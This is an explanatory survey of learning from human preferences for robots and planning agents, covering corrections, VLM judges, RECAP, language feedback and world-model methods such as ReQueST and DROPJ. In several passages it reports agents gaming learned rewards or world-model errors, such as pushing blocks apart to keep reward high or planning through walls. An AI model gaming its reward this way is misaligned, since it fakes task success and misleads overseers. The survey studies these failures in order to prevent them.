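
Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to get several comparisons from each takeover. Their program predicts where the agent will go if it keeps repeating its current action and shows this path to the supervisor, who can step in before anything goes wrong. The program then assumes that the supervisor's action would also have been better in the next $L$ predicted states. If a car is drifting towards a barrier on its right, steering left is correct for the next few steps, but after too many it would take the car into oncoming traffic. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that reflects the trade-off between leaving out risky situations when $L$ is small and producing wrong labels when it is large. They tested the method only on simulated driving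 and robot-arm tasks, without the delays and sensor errors of a real machine.

### Robots for people who disagree

All these methods learn one idea of good behaviour, often from one annotator. Kim and colleagues instead sort users into groups with similar preferences. They don't give each user a separate policy because powered exoskeletons for medical use are regulated in the United States and need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer might manage this for three or five policies, but hardly for one per wearer, so the method lets it choose the number of groups.

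In Kim and colleagues' main test, 30 simulated users each rated 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, energy efficiency and a regular gait. With three or five groups and no labelling errors, the method outperformed shared and individual policies in all four simulated environments, even for the worst-served 30% of users. This advantage mostly remained when errors changed 16% or 28% of the ratings.

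Before using any ratings, Kim and colleagues trained part of the reward model on unlabelled movement data from all users. On a two-legged walker, average satisfaction among the worst-served users was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.19 without both this initial training and the small influence that users have on other groups' models.

But the users were programs that applied the same three criteria with different weights. Real people may notice different things about a gait, and a person may want a slower one when tired. Kim and colleagues plan to work with real people and robots next.

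### Preference training for vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions. Torne and colleagues fine-tuned their real-robot policies from a publicly available VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$. A pretrained VLA can serve as the reference policy that a robot trained from scratch lacks, so in principle developers can use the methods that work for language models.

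DPO, for example, needs to know how much more likely a whole trial $\tau$ has become under the new policy. The physics of the world affects its probability equally under both policies and cancels, which leaves a sum over the actions:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

If two trials start from the same situation and chance has little effect on them, the DPO loss can compare these sums just as it compares two answers to a prompt. The comparisons can come from models instead of people. According to Torne and colleagues, GRAPE (2024) uses a pretrained vision-language model and gets denser feedback by evaluating individual steps of a task, while NORA-1.5 uses a world model.

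Long trials make it hard to work out which action mattered. At ten actions a second, a one-minute trial contains 600 actions. If training makes each action in the preferred trial 1% more likely and leaves the rejected trial unchanged, the sum of the preferred trial's log-probabilities rises by about 6. With DPO's coefficient $\beta$ set to 1, the predicted probability of the person's choice is already 99.7%. The loss is almost zero, although training has not yet separated the actions that mattered from the rest.

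Many recent VLAs are also hard to train with DPO because they generate actions by *flow matching*, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. DPO needs the probability of a particular movement, and flow matching makes that hard to calculate. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, cite the same difficulty as a reason to avoid standard policy-gradient algorithms.

### Outcomes and corrections in place of comparisons

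Amin and colleagues work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, does not ask people to compare trials. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, and each attempt gets a label for its outcome. An expert may take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A value function $V$ trains on all the attempts so far. It learns to recognise failures and to predict how long the robot will take to finish.
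3. The program uses $V$ to estimate whether each action made things go better than expected. The policy then trains on all the data, with a tag that marks the better actions.

When the robot is working, it always receives the tag for better actions. Both networks are first pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and the value function also helps tag the actions in those demonstrations.

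The tag depends on the advantage of an action over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

In Torne and colleagues' version, the reward is −1 for each step before the end, 0 for success and −100 for failure. If $V$ predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps, its value is −100. If it predicts 30 more steps after the robot has worked for 50, the advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it instead predicts 80 more, the advantage is −30, perhaps because the fold slipped.

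The tag changes the policy through Bayes' rule. If the policy grips a box from the side 80% of the time and from above 20%, and these grips receive the tag in 25% and 75% of cases, asking for tagged actions changes the proportions to 57% and 43%. The policy moves towards the better grip but stays fairly close to its earlier behaviour. Amin and colleagues also give a formula for a stronger version, which raises the tag's influence to a power $\beta$. With $\beta=2$, the policy would grip the box from above 69% of the time.

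On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes used for real packaging in a factory. These tasks are much longer and messier than a backflip, though the results come from the company itself.

A chatbot pipeline fits a reward model to people's choices between answers. In RECAP, outcome labels define the reward, and the value function distributes it across the steps of an attempt. An outcome label, like a comparison, provides at most one bit, but the timing of the attempt adds information without further labeling. In a successful attempt of 600 steps, the time remaining is known at every step, whereas a comparison only indicates which of two total rewards should be larger. Outcomes also determine the value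 of finishing, which can't be determined from comparisons of equally long clips.

A robot can learn from a comparison that one failed fold was worse than another, but not how to fix either. Expert corrections add examples of what to do instead.

### When comparisons are worth asking for

Evidence from real robots favours success labels and corrections for tasks with a clear outcome. Ordinary comparisons did no better than imitating successful attempts in Torne and colleagues' tests, and the intervention methods in Mo and colleagues' tests needed a task reward to work well.

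The opposite happened when successes were rare. In one of Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. A RECAP-style method succeeded 17% of the time, a policy trained on ordinary comparisons of 70 pairs of trials succeeded 73% of the time, and the freeform method reached 84%. If nearly every attempt fails, success labels barely distinguish the attempts, but a person can still see that one got further than another. However, the test left out RECAP's corrections and large-scale pretraining, and Torne and colleagues did not repeat it on the real robots.

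Outcome labels can be unreliable too. Mo and colleagues' success classifier is a learned reward, so a policy might exploit the classifier's mistakes. They also found that tasks with ambiguous outcomes were harder to learn.

A success label, even a correct one, doesn't show how the robot succeeded. On the table-setting task, policies trained on successes put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. In Mo and colleagues' bell task, a policy trained without the preference term rushed to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell, which risked tipping it over. A robot might also hand someone a knife without injuring them nine times out of ten, but with the blade pointing at them. Comparisons are useful for judging style, comfort and safety margins because a person can prefer one successful trial to another. But Lin and colleagues also got useful judgements of quality from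 an expert's grades, and an engineer can write some safety limits directly into the controller.

Comparisons may become more useful as a robot improves. An outcome label carries one bit of information when half of the robot's attempts succeed, but only 0.29 bits when 95% succeed. In the shorts-folding task, annotators at first mostly judged whether each fold had happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, they judged wrinkles and alignment instead.

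## Which parts of the method need language

Training a chatbot from comparisons takes the same steps as training a robot to do a backflip, plus several that require language. Developers start with a language model pretrained on a large amount of text and give it written instructions. They can also write principles for good answers, have another model make some of the comparisons, and have a model criticise answers in writing.

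### The chatbot pipeline, part by part

The *pretrained policy* gives people behavior they can compare. GPT-2 builds text from about 50,000 word pieces, so a model that chose them at random would write any particular ten-piece sentence about once in $10^{47}$ tries. Its output would be gibberish, and nobody could usefully compare two samples of it. People can compare a robot's random movements because some go in the right direction, and the 2017 robots started from random weights. On tasks too hard to learn that way, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations can serve as the starting point instead of a language model. But a few recorded games of Qbert help only with Qbert, while text covers nearly every subject people ask about.

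The *instruction* picks one task out of many. The backflipping robot has only one task, so it needs no instruction. An agent with several can receive a task number, a picture of the goal or a set of target scores. Torne and colleagues tested target scores on a simulated robot that puts a nut on one of two pegs, using a reward model that took no words. The recorded trials included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When given high target scores for speed and for the right peg, the policy placed nuts on the right peg faster than any recorded trial had. Its throughput was 1.6 times that of a policy trained on overall comparisons. However, a user can't ask such a policy for anything outside the criteria it trained on.

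*Sampled outputs* and *comparisons* work as well with clips as with answers. A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, and a simulator can restart from a saved state, but a physical robot never returns to exactly the same situation. Raters also see less in a clip than in a written answer, because the camera doesn't show forces.

The *reward model* and the *policy update* don't need language, because they operate only on numbers and their formulas don't depend on what the numbers describe. In chatbots, the reward model usually starts as a copy of the pretrained language model, while the 2017 reward models started from random weights and had to learn from the comparisons how to recognize a fall. The policy update works just as well without text, although a KL penalty is useful only with a good reference policy.

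*Written principles* do need language. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against principles written in ordinary English. A controller that maps joint angles to torques can't process text. Engineers can turn some principles into fixed limits, for example on force, and raters can compare clips on a separate criterion such as hygiene. But unlike a force limit, a single written principle can cover situations that nobody thought to list.

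*Model-generated labels* require a model that already has some information about the task. It can be a vision-language model, but a world model or a success classifier also works.

*Written critiques* help a chatbot because it can read the criticism and try again. Torne and colleagues note that current vision-language-action models can't react to feedback this way, even though they accept written instructions. The closest substitute is for a person to take over and correct the movement, which shows the robot what to do but not why.

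| Part | What can replace text in a control agent | What the agent loses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | Imitation of demonstrations | Competence in many subjects from the start | Needs a pretrained model of some kind |
| Instruction | Task number, goal image or target scores | Tasks outside a fixed set | Needs no language |
| Sampled outputs | Clips of behaviour | Cheap samples from identical starting points | Needs no language |
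| Comparison | A person watching two clips | A full view of what happened | Needs no language |
| Reward model | A network that takes images or sensor readings | Prior knowledge of what people judge by | Needs no language |
| Policy update | The same algorithms | Nothing | Needs no language |
| Written principles | Fixed limits, or comparisons on separate criteria | Guidance for cases nobody listed | Needs language |
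| Model-generated labels | World model or success classifier | A goal that anyone can change by rewriting a sentence | Needs a pretrained model of some kind |
| Written critiques | Takeovers and corrected actions | The reason for the correction | Needs language |

The chatbot method applies almost unchanged to robots that produce text. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot that pushes coloured blocks around a table. One network turns an instruction such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into a written sub-task, and another turns the sub-task into a movement. The program samples several pairs of sub-task and movement, and a separately trained model scores how well the words match the movement and the camera image. The highest- and lowest-scoring pairs become the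 preferred and rejected examples for a method related to DPO that needs no reference policy. This training updates only the network that writes the sub-tasks. The resulting movements were about as good as those from fully supervised training, but the experiment provides little evidence about robots that don't write.

### The annotators had instructions

In the 2017 Atari and MuJoCo experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences about each task before showing them any clips. The contractors therefore used language to learn the task, but the agents used none and received only the contractors' choices.

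The raters needed those sentences because the goal determines which clip is better. A hopper that stands still is better than one that jumps far and then falls on its face if the goal is balance, but perhaps not if the goal is distance.

The training loop can run without natural language if a synthetic oracle makes the comparisons. But someone must have already written the reward that the oracle uses, so there is little reason to learn it from comparisons.

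### A vision-language model as the judge

A vision-language model can do the contractor's job, including reading the instruction. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used one to label random pairs of images from PEBBLE's training loop. The policy and the reward model start from random weights. The vision-language model receives both images and a written goal, such as minimising the distance between a cube and a hole, and first describes how well each image meets the goal. It then receives this description in a second query and answers "first image", "second image" or "no difference". The program discards pairs labelled "no difference".

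The seven tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. On all except cloth folding, the agent did at least as well as one trained on an oracle's comparisons. It did better on the cube task, perhaps because the official reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for sweeping it.

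When Wang and colleagues asked the vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison, the agent did worse on every task. For the drawer task, most scores were 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. When the reward was based on how closely an image matched the goal text in a pretrained model, the agent solved only the pole task. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that absolute ratings made better use of such models than comparisons did, so the problem may be raw decimal scores rather than ratings in general.

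On every task the model gave more correct labels than incorrect ones, but its mistakes and refusals were concentrated among pairs that showed similar progress. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in five newer models by varying how far apart the paired frames were in recorded demonstrations of robot-arm tasks.

| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when the model answered |
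|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| More than 30 | 28.3% | 99.7% |

An answer that is right 61.5% of the time carries only about 0.04 bits of information. The models' error rate on distant frames is far below the 5–10% error rate of the human annotators in the 2018 Atari experiments, but this comparison makes the models look better than they are. All the frames came from demonstrations, so the test contained no fake grasps or other behaviour that only looks like success.

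Distant frames are easy to label, but the reward model may already rank them correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict whether the vision-language model would answer a question, and chose questions by multiplying that prediction by the expected information gain. On the drawer task, the success rate was 14% with random questions, 21% with questions chosen by information gain alone, 70% with predicted answerability alone, and 81% with the product. These tests used a program that imitated the models' errors, and results varied widely between runs.

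With real model labels, the agent reached 30% success on the drawer after 960 questions, of which 29.6% got no answer. RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 questions to reach the same rate, and 55.5% of them got no answer. Each had received about 700 usable answers when it reached 30%, so the agent needed fewer questions almost entirely because it asked fewer unanswerable ones.

SPEAR also has the model write a rough reward program from the task description. The agent trains on this program until it stops improving, then switches to the learned reward. Random actions occasionally interrupt the policy to keep its behaviour varied. The table gives average success rates on six robot-arm tasks at the end of training.

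| Method | Source of the reward | Six tasks | Drawer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image–text similarity | Match between image and task description | 14.9% | 0% |
| PEBBLE | Comparisons by an oracle | 51.4% | 10.0% |
| Text2Reward | Program written by a model | 63.4% | 34.8% |
| RL-VLM-F | Comparisons by a model | 65.1% | 33.9% |
| SPEAR | Written program, then comparisons by a model | 88.9% | 86.4% |

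PEBBLE did worse than RL-VLM-F even with perfect answers, so label quality can't explain the ranking. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer in earlier tests, but here it got at most 4,000 in a run of a million steps. SPEAR's lead comes only partly from language. In a separate test with simulated answers, the agent succeeded 25% of the time without the written program or the random actions, 67% with the program alone, 74% with the random actions alone, and 88% with both.

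Even poor labels may do little harm if the agent also receives a true success reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) added a learned bonus to such a reward on a door-opening task and deliberately corrupted the labels. All the runs beat training without the bonus, including those in which most labels were wrong. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, though wrong labels can still slow learning. If an agent is trained only on the learned reward, wrong labels can change which policy is optimal.

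A vision-language model can also label data for methods without a reward model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trained policies for simulated and real robot arms directly on preferences from Google's Gemini. The method randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep the policy from fitting mistaken labels.

Each question in Wu and colleagues' simulations took the model about 30 seconds, six to ten times as long as the 2017 contractors needed, though a model can run without breaks. The team also trained a real arm to open a drawer, slide a window and push a ball, using a smaller model to make the comparisons. The drawer task took 720 comparisons, which a person could have made in less than an hour. But somebody had to close the drawer by hand after each of about 364 attempts, so the model replaced only the lighter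 part of the human work.

These judges also see less than a person watching a clip. RL-VLM-F and SPEAR compared single images. In the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the arm invisible so the model would attend to the object. A single image can show whether a drawer is open, but it can't show whether the robot yanked it, and it can't show a backflip.

### Telling the robot what to change

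A person who says "move farther from the stove" gives a direction as well as a judgement. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, turn such comments into comparisons. One network converts a trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a pretrained language model, T5, converts a sentence into another list $\psi$. Training uses pairs of trajectories with a sentence that describes how $B$ differs from $A$, and minimises

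$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\left(\psi^\top(\phi_B-\phi_A)\right)$$

so that the sentence points in the direction of the change. When a user later comments on a trajectory, $\phi+\psi$ stands for an imaginary trajectory that follows the advice. The reward model then learns, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that the user prefers it to the original:

$$P(\text{improved}\succ\text{original})=\text{logistic}\left(r(\phi+\psi)-r(\phi)\right)$$

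The user could have asked for something else, such as more speed, so the model also learns to score the improved trajectory above the ones that other comments would have led to. If a comment amounts to choosing one of three features and a direction, it carries up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two clips.

This works properly only if the reward is non-linear. With a linear reward $r(\phi)=w^\top\phi$, the difference above is just $w^\top\psi$, whichever trajectory the user saw. A user who says "farther" when the arm is too close and "closer" when it is too far would then seem to contradict themselves. Hirota and colleagues use a neural network, which can learn that there is a best distance.

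Ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook above a stove without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 comments in one session and 20 comparisons in another, and half gave the comments first. Survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for comments, and people gave higher ratings to the trajectories chosen by the reward model learned from comments. Comments took 11.3% less time per question, even though people had to type them, because each required watching one trajectory instead of two. Nine people found comments time-efficient, while one said the same of comparisons. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

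The system could learn from 20 comments because it had already trained on 321 trajectories and 496 sentences. A program had paired the trajectories with the sentences using hand-written features for the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. These were largely the things users would want to comment on. Comments that are vague, such as "be careful around that stove", or that mention objects missing from this data don't work reliably. Users also chose only among 32 recorded trajectories, so the study measured how well the system learned their preferences but didn't test whether a policy could act on them.

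### Giving reasons with a choice

Another way to get more from a comparison is to ask why. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle driving around obstacles. Annotators picked the better clip and ticked reasons from a fixed list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons:

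$$L = L_{\text{choice}}+\alpha L_{\text{reason}}+\beta L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The last term penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, and doesn't involve reasons. The policy then trained on the ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators who didn't know which policy was which also judged pairs of test runs. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal without a collision and how often the annotators chose it.

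| Training of the reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen, weight 0.1 | Chosen, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons and smoothing both helped in every column, but smoothing helped more. The policy trained without any human reward succeeded 67.5% of the time, so a reward model fitted to choices alone did not improve the success rate. Reasons may have helped partly by keeping the learned reward from overfitting a small dataset, which a penalty can also do without further human input. Reasons did seem to improve safety, since the policies trained with all three terms kept the greatest distance from obstacles at both weights.

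The reasons also involved little language. The reward model received them only as a row of ticked and unticked boxes, and buttons labelled with pictures instead of words would have produced the same data.

### Why the method worked so well for chatbots

On one reading, the core of RLHF does not depend on language. It needs some behaviour, a judge who can say which of two examples is better, and a network to adjust, so it should work for any agent trained by gradients. On the other reading, RLHF relies on concepts the model learned from text before the comparisons began. A pretrained language model already represents politeness, relevance and harm because people write about them all the time, so the comparisons mainly had to indicate which of these concepts to favour.

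Simulated walking robots and Atari agents learned from human comparisons before any chatbot did, which supports the claim that the core of the method doesn't need language. RL-VLM-F is stronger evidence because only the judge, a vision-language model, was pretrained. The policy and the reward model started with random weights and still learned to open a drawer from the judge's labels alone. Some part of the system has to recognize an open drawer from the start, but that part can be the judge. In the 2017 experiments, human contractors filled this role by judging the agents' behavior.

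The argument for pretraining is that it makes the same amount of feedback useful in more situations. In 2017, the 5,500 human answers collected for each Atari game were no use for any other game. Ziegler and colleagues got good results with about 5,000 comparisons when they taught GPT-2 a style, such as cheerfulness, that it could apply to passages on any subject. GPT-2 didn't have to learn what cheerful writing is from the comparisons, because it had already learned that in pretraining. The KL penalty suits this approach because it favours behaviour that the reference policy already shows.

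But that is an argument for pretraining, which doesn't have to involve language. Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method avoided the need for most of the human answers by pretraining on other robot tasks, without text. However, the new tasks were similar to the old ones. Text covers a far wider range of subjects, including qualities such as tact that are hard to find in recordings of a robot arm.

Gao and colleagues' reward models were pretrained language models, yet they still needed thousands of comparisons to be of much use. The loop therefore does not seem to depend on language, but its low cost and wide reach in chatbots probably depend on what the model had learned beforehand.

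Chatbots can't show whether that earlier learning had to be linguistic, because they both learned the concepts from text and produce text. Robots would allow a better test. Researchers could keep the robot, the comparisons and the training algorithm fixed and vary only whether the reward model's starting weights are random, pretrained on video alone, or pretrained on video with text. They would then train policies on each reward in rooms and with objects that no rater had seen. If video alone did as well as video with text, language would be just a convenient source of pretraining data. If text helped mainly with judgements such as "careful" or "hygienic", the concepts learned from language would themselves matter. The experiments with vision-language judges don't answer this question, because they change the source of the comparisons while the reward model still learns from scratch.

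## Agents that plan with a world model

The robots and game players described so far mostly use a trained policy that turns each observation directly into an action. When an agent with a world model needs to act, it can instead predict where several courses of action would lead and choose the one with the best result. The learned reward then has to score predicted events, including some that could not happen.

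### Choosing an action by prediction

Take a racing game that shows a car from above. An agent that uses *model predictive control*, a common planning method, repeats five steps:

1. An encoder compresses the current image into a short list of numbers, $\hat z_0$.
2. The program makes up many sequences of steering, accelerating and braking.
3. For each sequence, the world model $f$ predicts the states that would follow, one at a time: $\hat z_{t+1}=f(\hat z_t,a_t)$.
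4. The reward model scores every predicted state, and the program adds up the scores.
5. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, observes where it has ended up, and plans again.

The program is looking for the actions that maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\hat z_t,a_t)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, built an agent of this kind that collects apples in a 3D arena. It compares 128 random sequences of 100 steps, which is less than two seconds of play, and carries out 50 steps of the best one before planning again.

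When new answers change the reward model, a planner uses the new scores in its next plan, whereas a policy needs more training to catch up. But each of the planner's decisions takes a lot of computation (12,800 predicted steps in the apple game), and the planner ignores whatever lies beyond its horizon. If the nearest apple is three seconds away, the agent has to get some reward for approaching it, or all the sequences will score equally well.

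An agent that plans with a world model can use human comparisons in three ways. The comparisons can train the reward model, as they would when training a policy. People can also compare clips generated by the world model, so nobody has to run the agent to get them. Finally, people can judge the world model's predictions, in which case their answers correct the world model and do not change the reward.

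### LeCun's fixed costs and trainable critic

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a general design for planning agents in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost of a predicted state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

Engineers write the *intrinsic costs* $\mathrm{IC}_i$, and training never changes them. In a robot they might penalise an empty battery or too much force on a joint. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ form a trainable *critic*, which learns from the agent's memory to predict the intrinsic costs that will follow from a state. For example, the critic can learn that a robot with a tenth of its charge left will soon incur the cost of an empty battery if it walks away from the charger. This lets the agent plan over a short horizon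 and still account for later costs. Another module sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task.

The critic in this design predicts costs that people have already specified. If these intrinsic costs omit something people care about, such as whether a movement frightens them, experience will not add it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has called this an unsolved alignment problem. Comparisons could partly fix it by training an extra cost term or by setting the weights of the existing ones. But an extra term fitted to people's answers would contain errors that a planner could exploit, and the intrinsic costs are fixed precisely so that the agent cannot learn to evade them.

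### Asking about behaviour that never happened

With a world model, people can judge a behaviour before the agent has ever tried it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which trains a world model on random play and then asks about imagined trajectories. To find one worth asking about, the program searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

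$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the world model and $J$ measures how useful the question would be. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectory realistic. The program alternates between four versions of $J$:

- *Uncertainty* is high where several reward models disagree.
- *High predicted reward* finds behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
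- *Low predicted reward* finds behaviour that the reward model considers dangerous, and adds examples of it to the data.
- *Novelty* is the distance from everything labelled so far.

Searching a world model for trajectories with high predicted reward is in effect deliberate reward hacking, done in simulation while a person can correct the reward model. The person can stop giving feedback once the highest-scoring trajectories look good and the lowest-scoring ones look bad.

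One test used a flat map with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. During training the agent started near the goal and had little reason to go near the trap, but in the test it started next to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never fell into the trap. Methods that used human feedback only on real behaviour learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

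Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour questions about imagined situations, and set $\lambda$ to zero so that the method could ask about any point on the map, even points the agent could not reach. In a racing game, the method worked best when every imagined trajectory followed the world model, partly because people would find unrealistic images hard to judge. In all these tests, a program answered the questions by labelling single steps as good, neutral or unsafe, not by comparing clips.

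Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in their 3D arena, where an agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the world model learned from their recordings. Another contractor spent 10 hours providing feedback to train the reward model. This contractor watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, with higher values near an apple and negative ones near the edge.

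Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, and all of those falls were mistakes by the contractors. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the easiest arena. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random.

In another arena, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and ignored the apples. ReQueST took its reward from the learned model instead and was the only method that could do the task.

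The human curves alone were not enough because they rewarded being close to an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to one and stay there. The researchers added a programmed bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose above a threshold and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant the agent had eaten the apple. They also tried the simpler labels from 2019, but only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the agent ate barely one apple per episode.

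Most of the human time, 160 of 170 hours, went into the world model. That time may be worthwhile if the same model is used for many tasks, since only the reward has to change. However, people can't always explore safely, even when they know what to avoid. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. There is no nearly unsafe state to record between holding the cup and breaking it. Recordings of plastic cups might help if the world model generalises from them.

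### Driving inside the learned simulator

ReQueST's search for good questions is slow. In a racing game it took over three minutes to produce one clip of 50 steps, and the person had to wait. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person produce the clips instead. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

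1. A world model trains on 600 recorded drives, some of them deliberately bad.
2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. The program cuts pairs of 20-step clips from these imagined drives. The person states whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which is better.
4. A reward model trains on the answers, and the agent plans with it in the real game.

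If only one clip is safe, the program records a preference for it with a target probability of 1. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets a target of only 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.75 is met once the scores differ by $\ln 3\approx1.1$, and training then stops widening the gap. No finite difference meets a target of 1, so the reward model tends to put a larger gap between safe and unsafe driving than between fast and slow driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that this puts safety first, but it shows only that safety preferences change an uncertain reward model more than speed preferences do. Whether the car then drives more safely has to be tested.

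The table compares the human time behind the best version of each method. "Labels" are the good, neutral or unsafe labels from ReQueST.

| Source of clips | Feedback | Answers | Seconds per answer | Feedback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST's search | Labels | 3,675 | 1.7 | 102 minutes |
| Person driving | Labels | 2,205 | 1.7 | 61 minutes |
| Person driving | Comparisons | 500 | 7.1 | 59 minutes |
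| Person driving | Comparisons with ties | 500 | 7.4 | 62 minutes |
| Person driving | Comparisons with safety reasons | 500 | 7.9 | 66 minutes |

ReQueST also required the person to wait 242 minutes for clips, while the other methods required five minutes of driving. After the first 20 minutes of feedback, comparisons produced clearly better driving than labels did for the same amount of human time.

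Over ten test drives, the car trained with safety reasons left the road significantly less often than the cars trained on comparisons alone. It slowed down for bends and scored significantly lower than the car trained on comparisons with ties. A standard agent trained on the true reward scored highest but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. DROPJ's agent spent none, not counting the bad driving in the recordings. The "real world" was also a video game, so driving on the grass did no real damage.

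Almost all the answers came from one person. A second person also answered all the safety questions, and the two disagreed on only 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip, excluding pairs that either had skipped. Cars trained on each person's answers drove about equally well. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into the answers about unsafe clips, the method still worked to some extent with 10% of them wrong but failed beyond 15%. A 15% error rate is not far above that of the annotators in the 2018 Atari experiments.

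A harder version added potholes and other cars. It needed 1,500 comparisons and 42 hours to train the world model. The person named the most serious problem in each pair. When potholes were given more weight than grass, the car swerved onto the grass to avoid them. When collisions were given much less weight, the car unexpectedly also hit more potholes, because the other cars pushed it into them.

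### When the mistake is in the world model

Suppose a world model has seen too few examples of one wall in a maze and predicts that the agent can walk through it. A planner that compares enough routes will find this shortcut and rate it above any route the agent can actually take. *Model exploitation* is the use of such errors to obtain high predicted returns that the agent would not get in the real environment. It resembles the exploitation of a reward model, but it can happen even when the reward is correct, as when the agent is rightly rewarded for reaching the exit but plans a route through the wall.

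Even rare errors in the world model matter, because a planner considers so many possibilities. The apple-collecting agent imagines 12,800 steps each time it plans. If each step independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that made a plan look better than it is, the agent would encounter at least one such error in 72% of its planning rounds. Frequent replanning limits the damage, since the agent soon observes that it is still on the wrong side of the wall. But if the world model has not changed, the next plan may lead into the wall again.

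Asking people to compare imagined clips can make this worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two clips of a maze with the same start and goal. One agent walks round the wall in seven steps, and the other passes through it in three. A person asked which agent does the task better may well choose the second because it arrives sooner. The reward model then learns to value the route through the wall, and the world model continues to predict that the route is open. In DROPJ, people could skip clips with obvious errors of this kind, which avoids the harm but doesn't correct the world model.

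Researchers have mostly dealt with model exploitation through pessimism. Some methods train several world models and subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the models' predictions differ. Others end an imagined trajectory once the predictions differ too much. Both keep the agent near situations it has data about, so it may miss a good route through an unfamiliar part of the maze. More recordings of that part would help, but they can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

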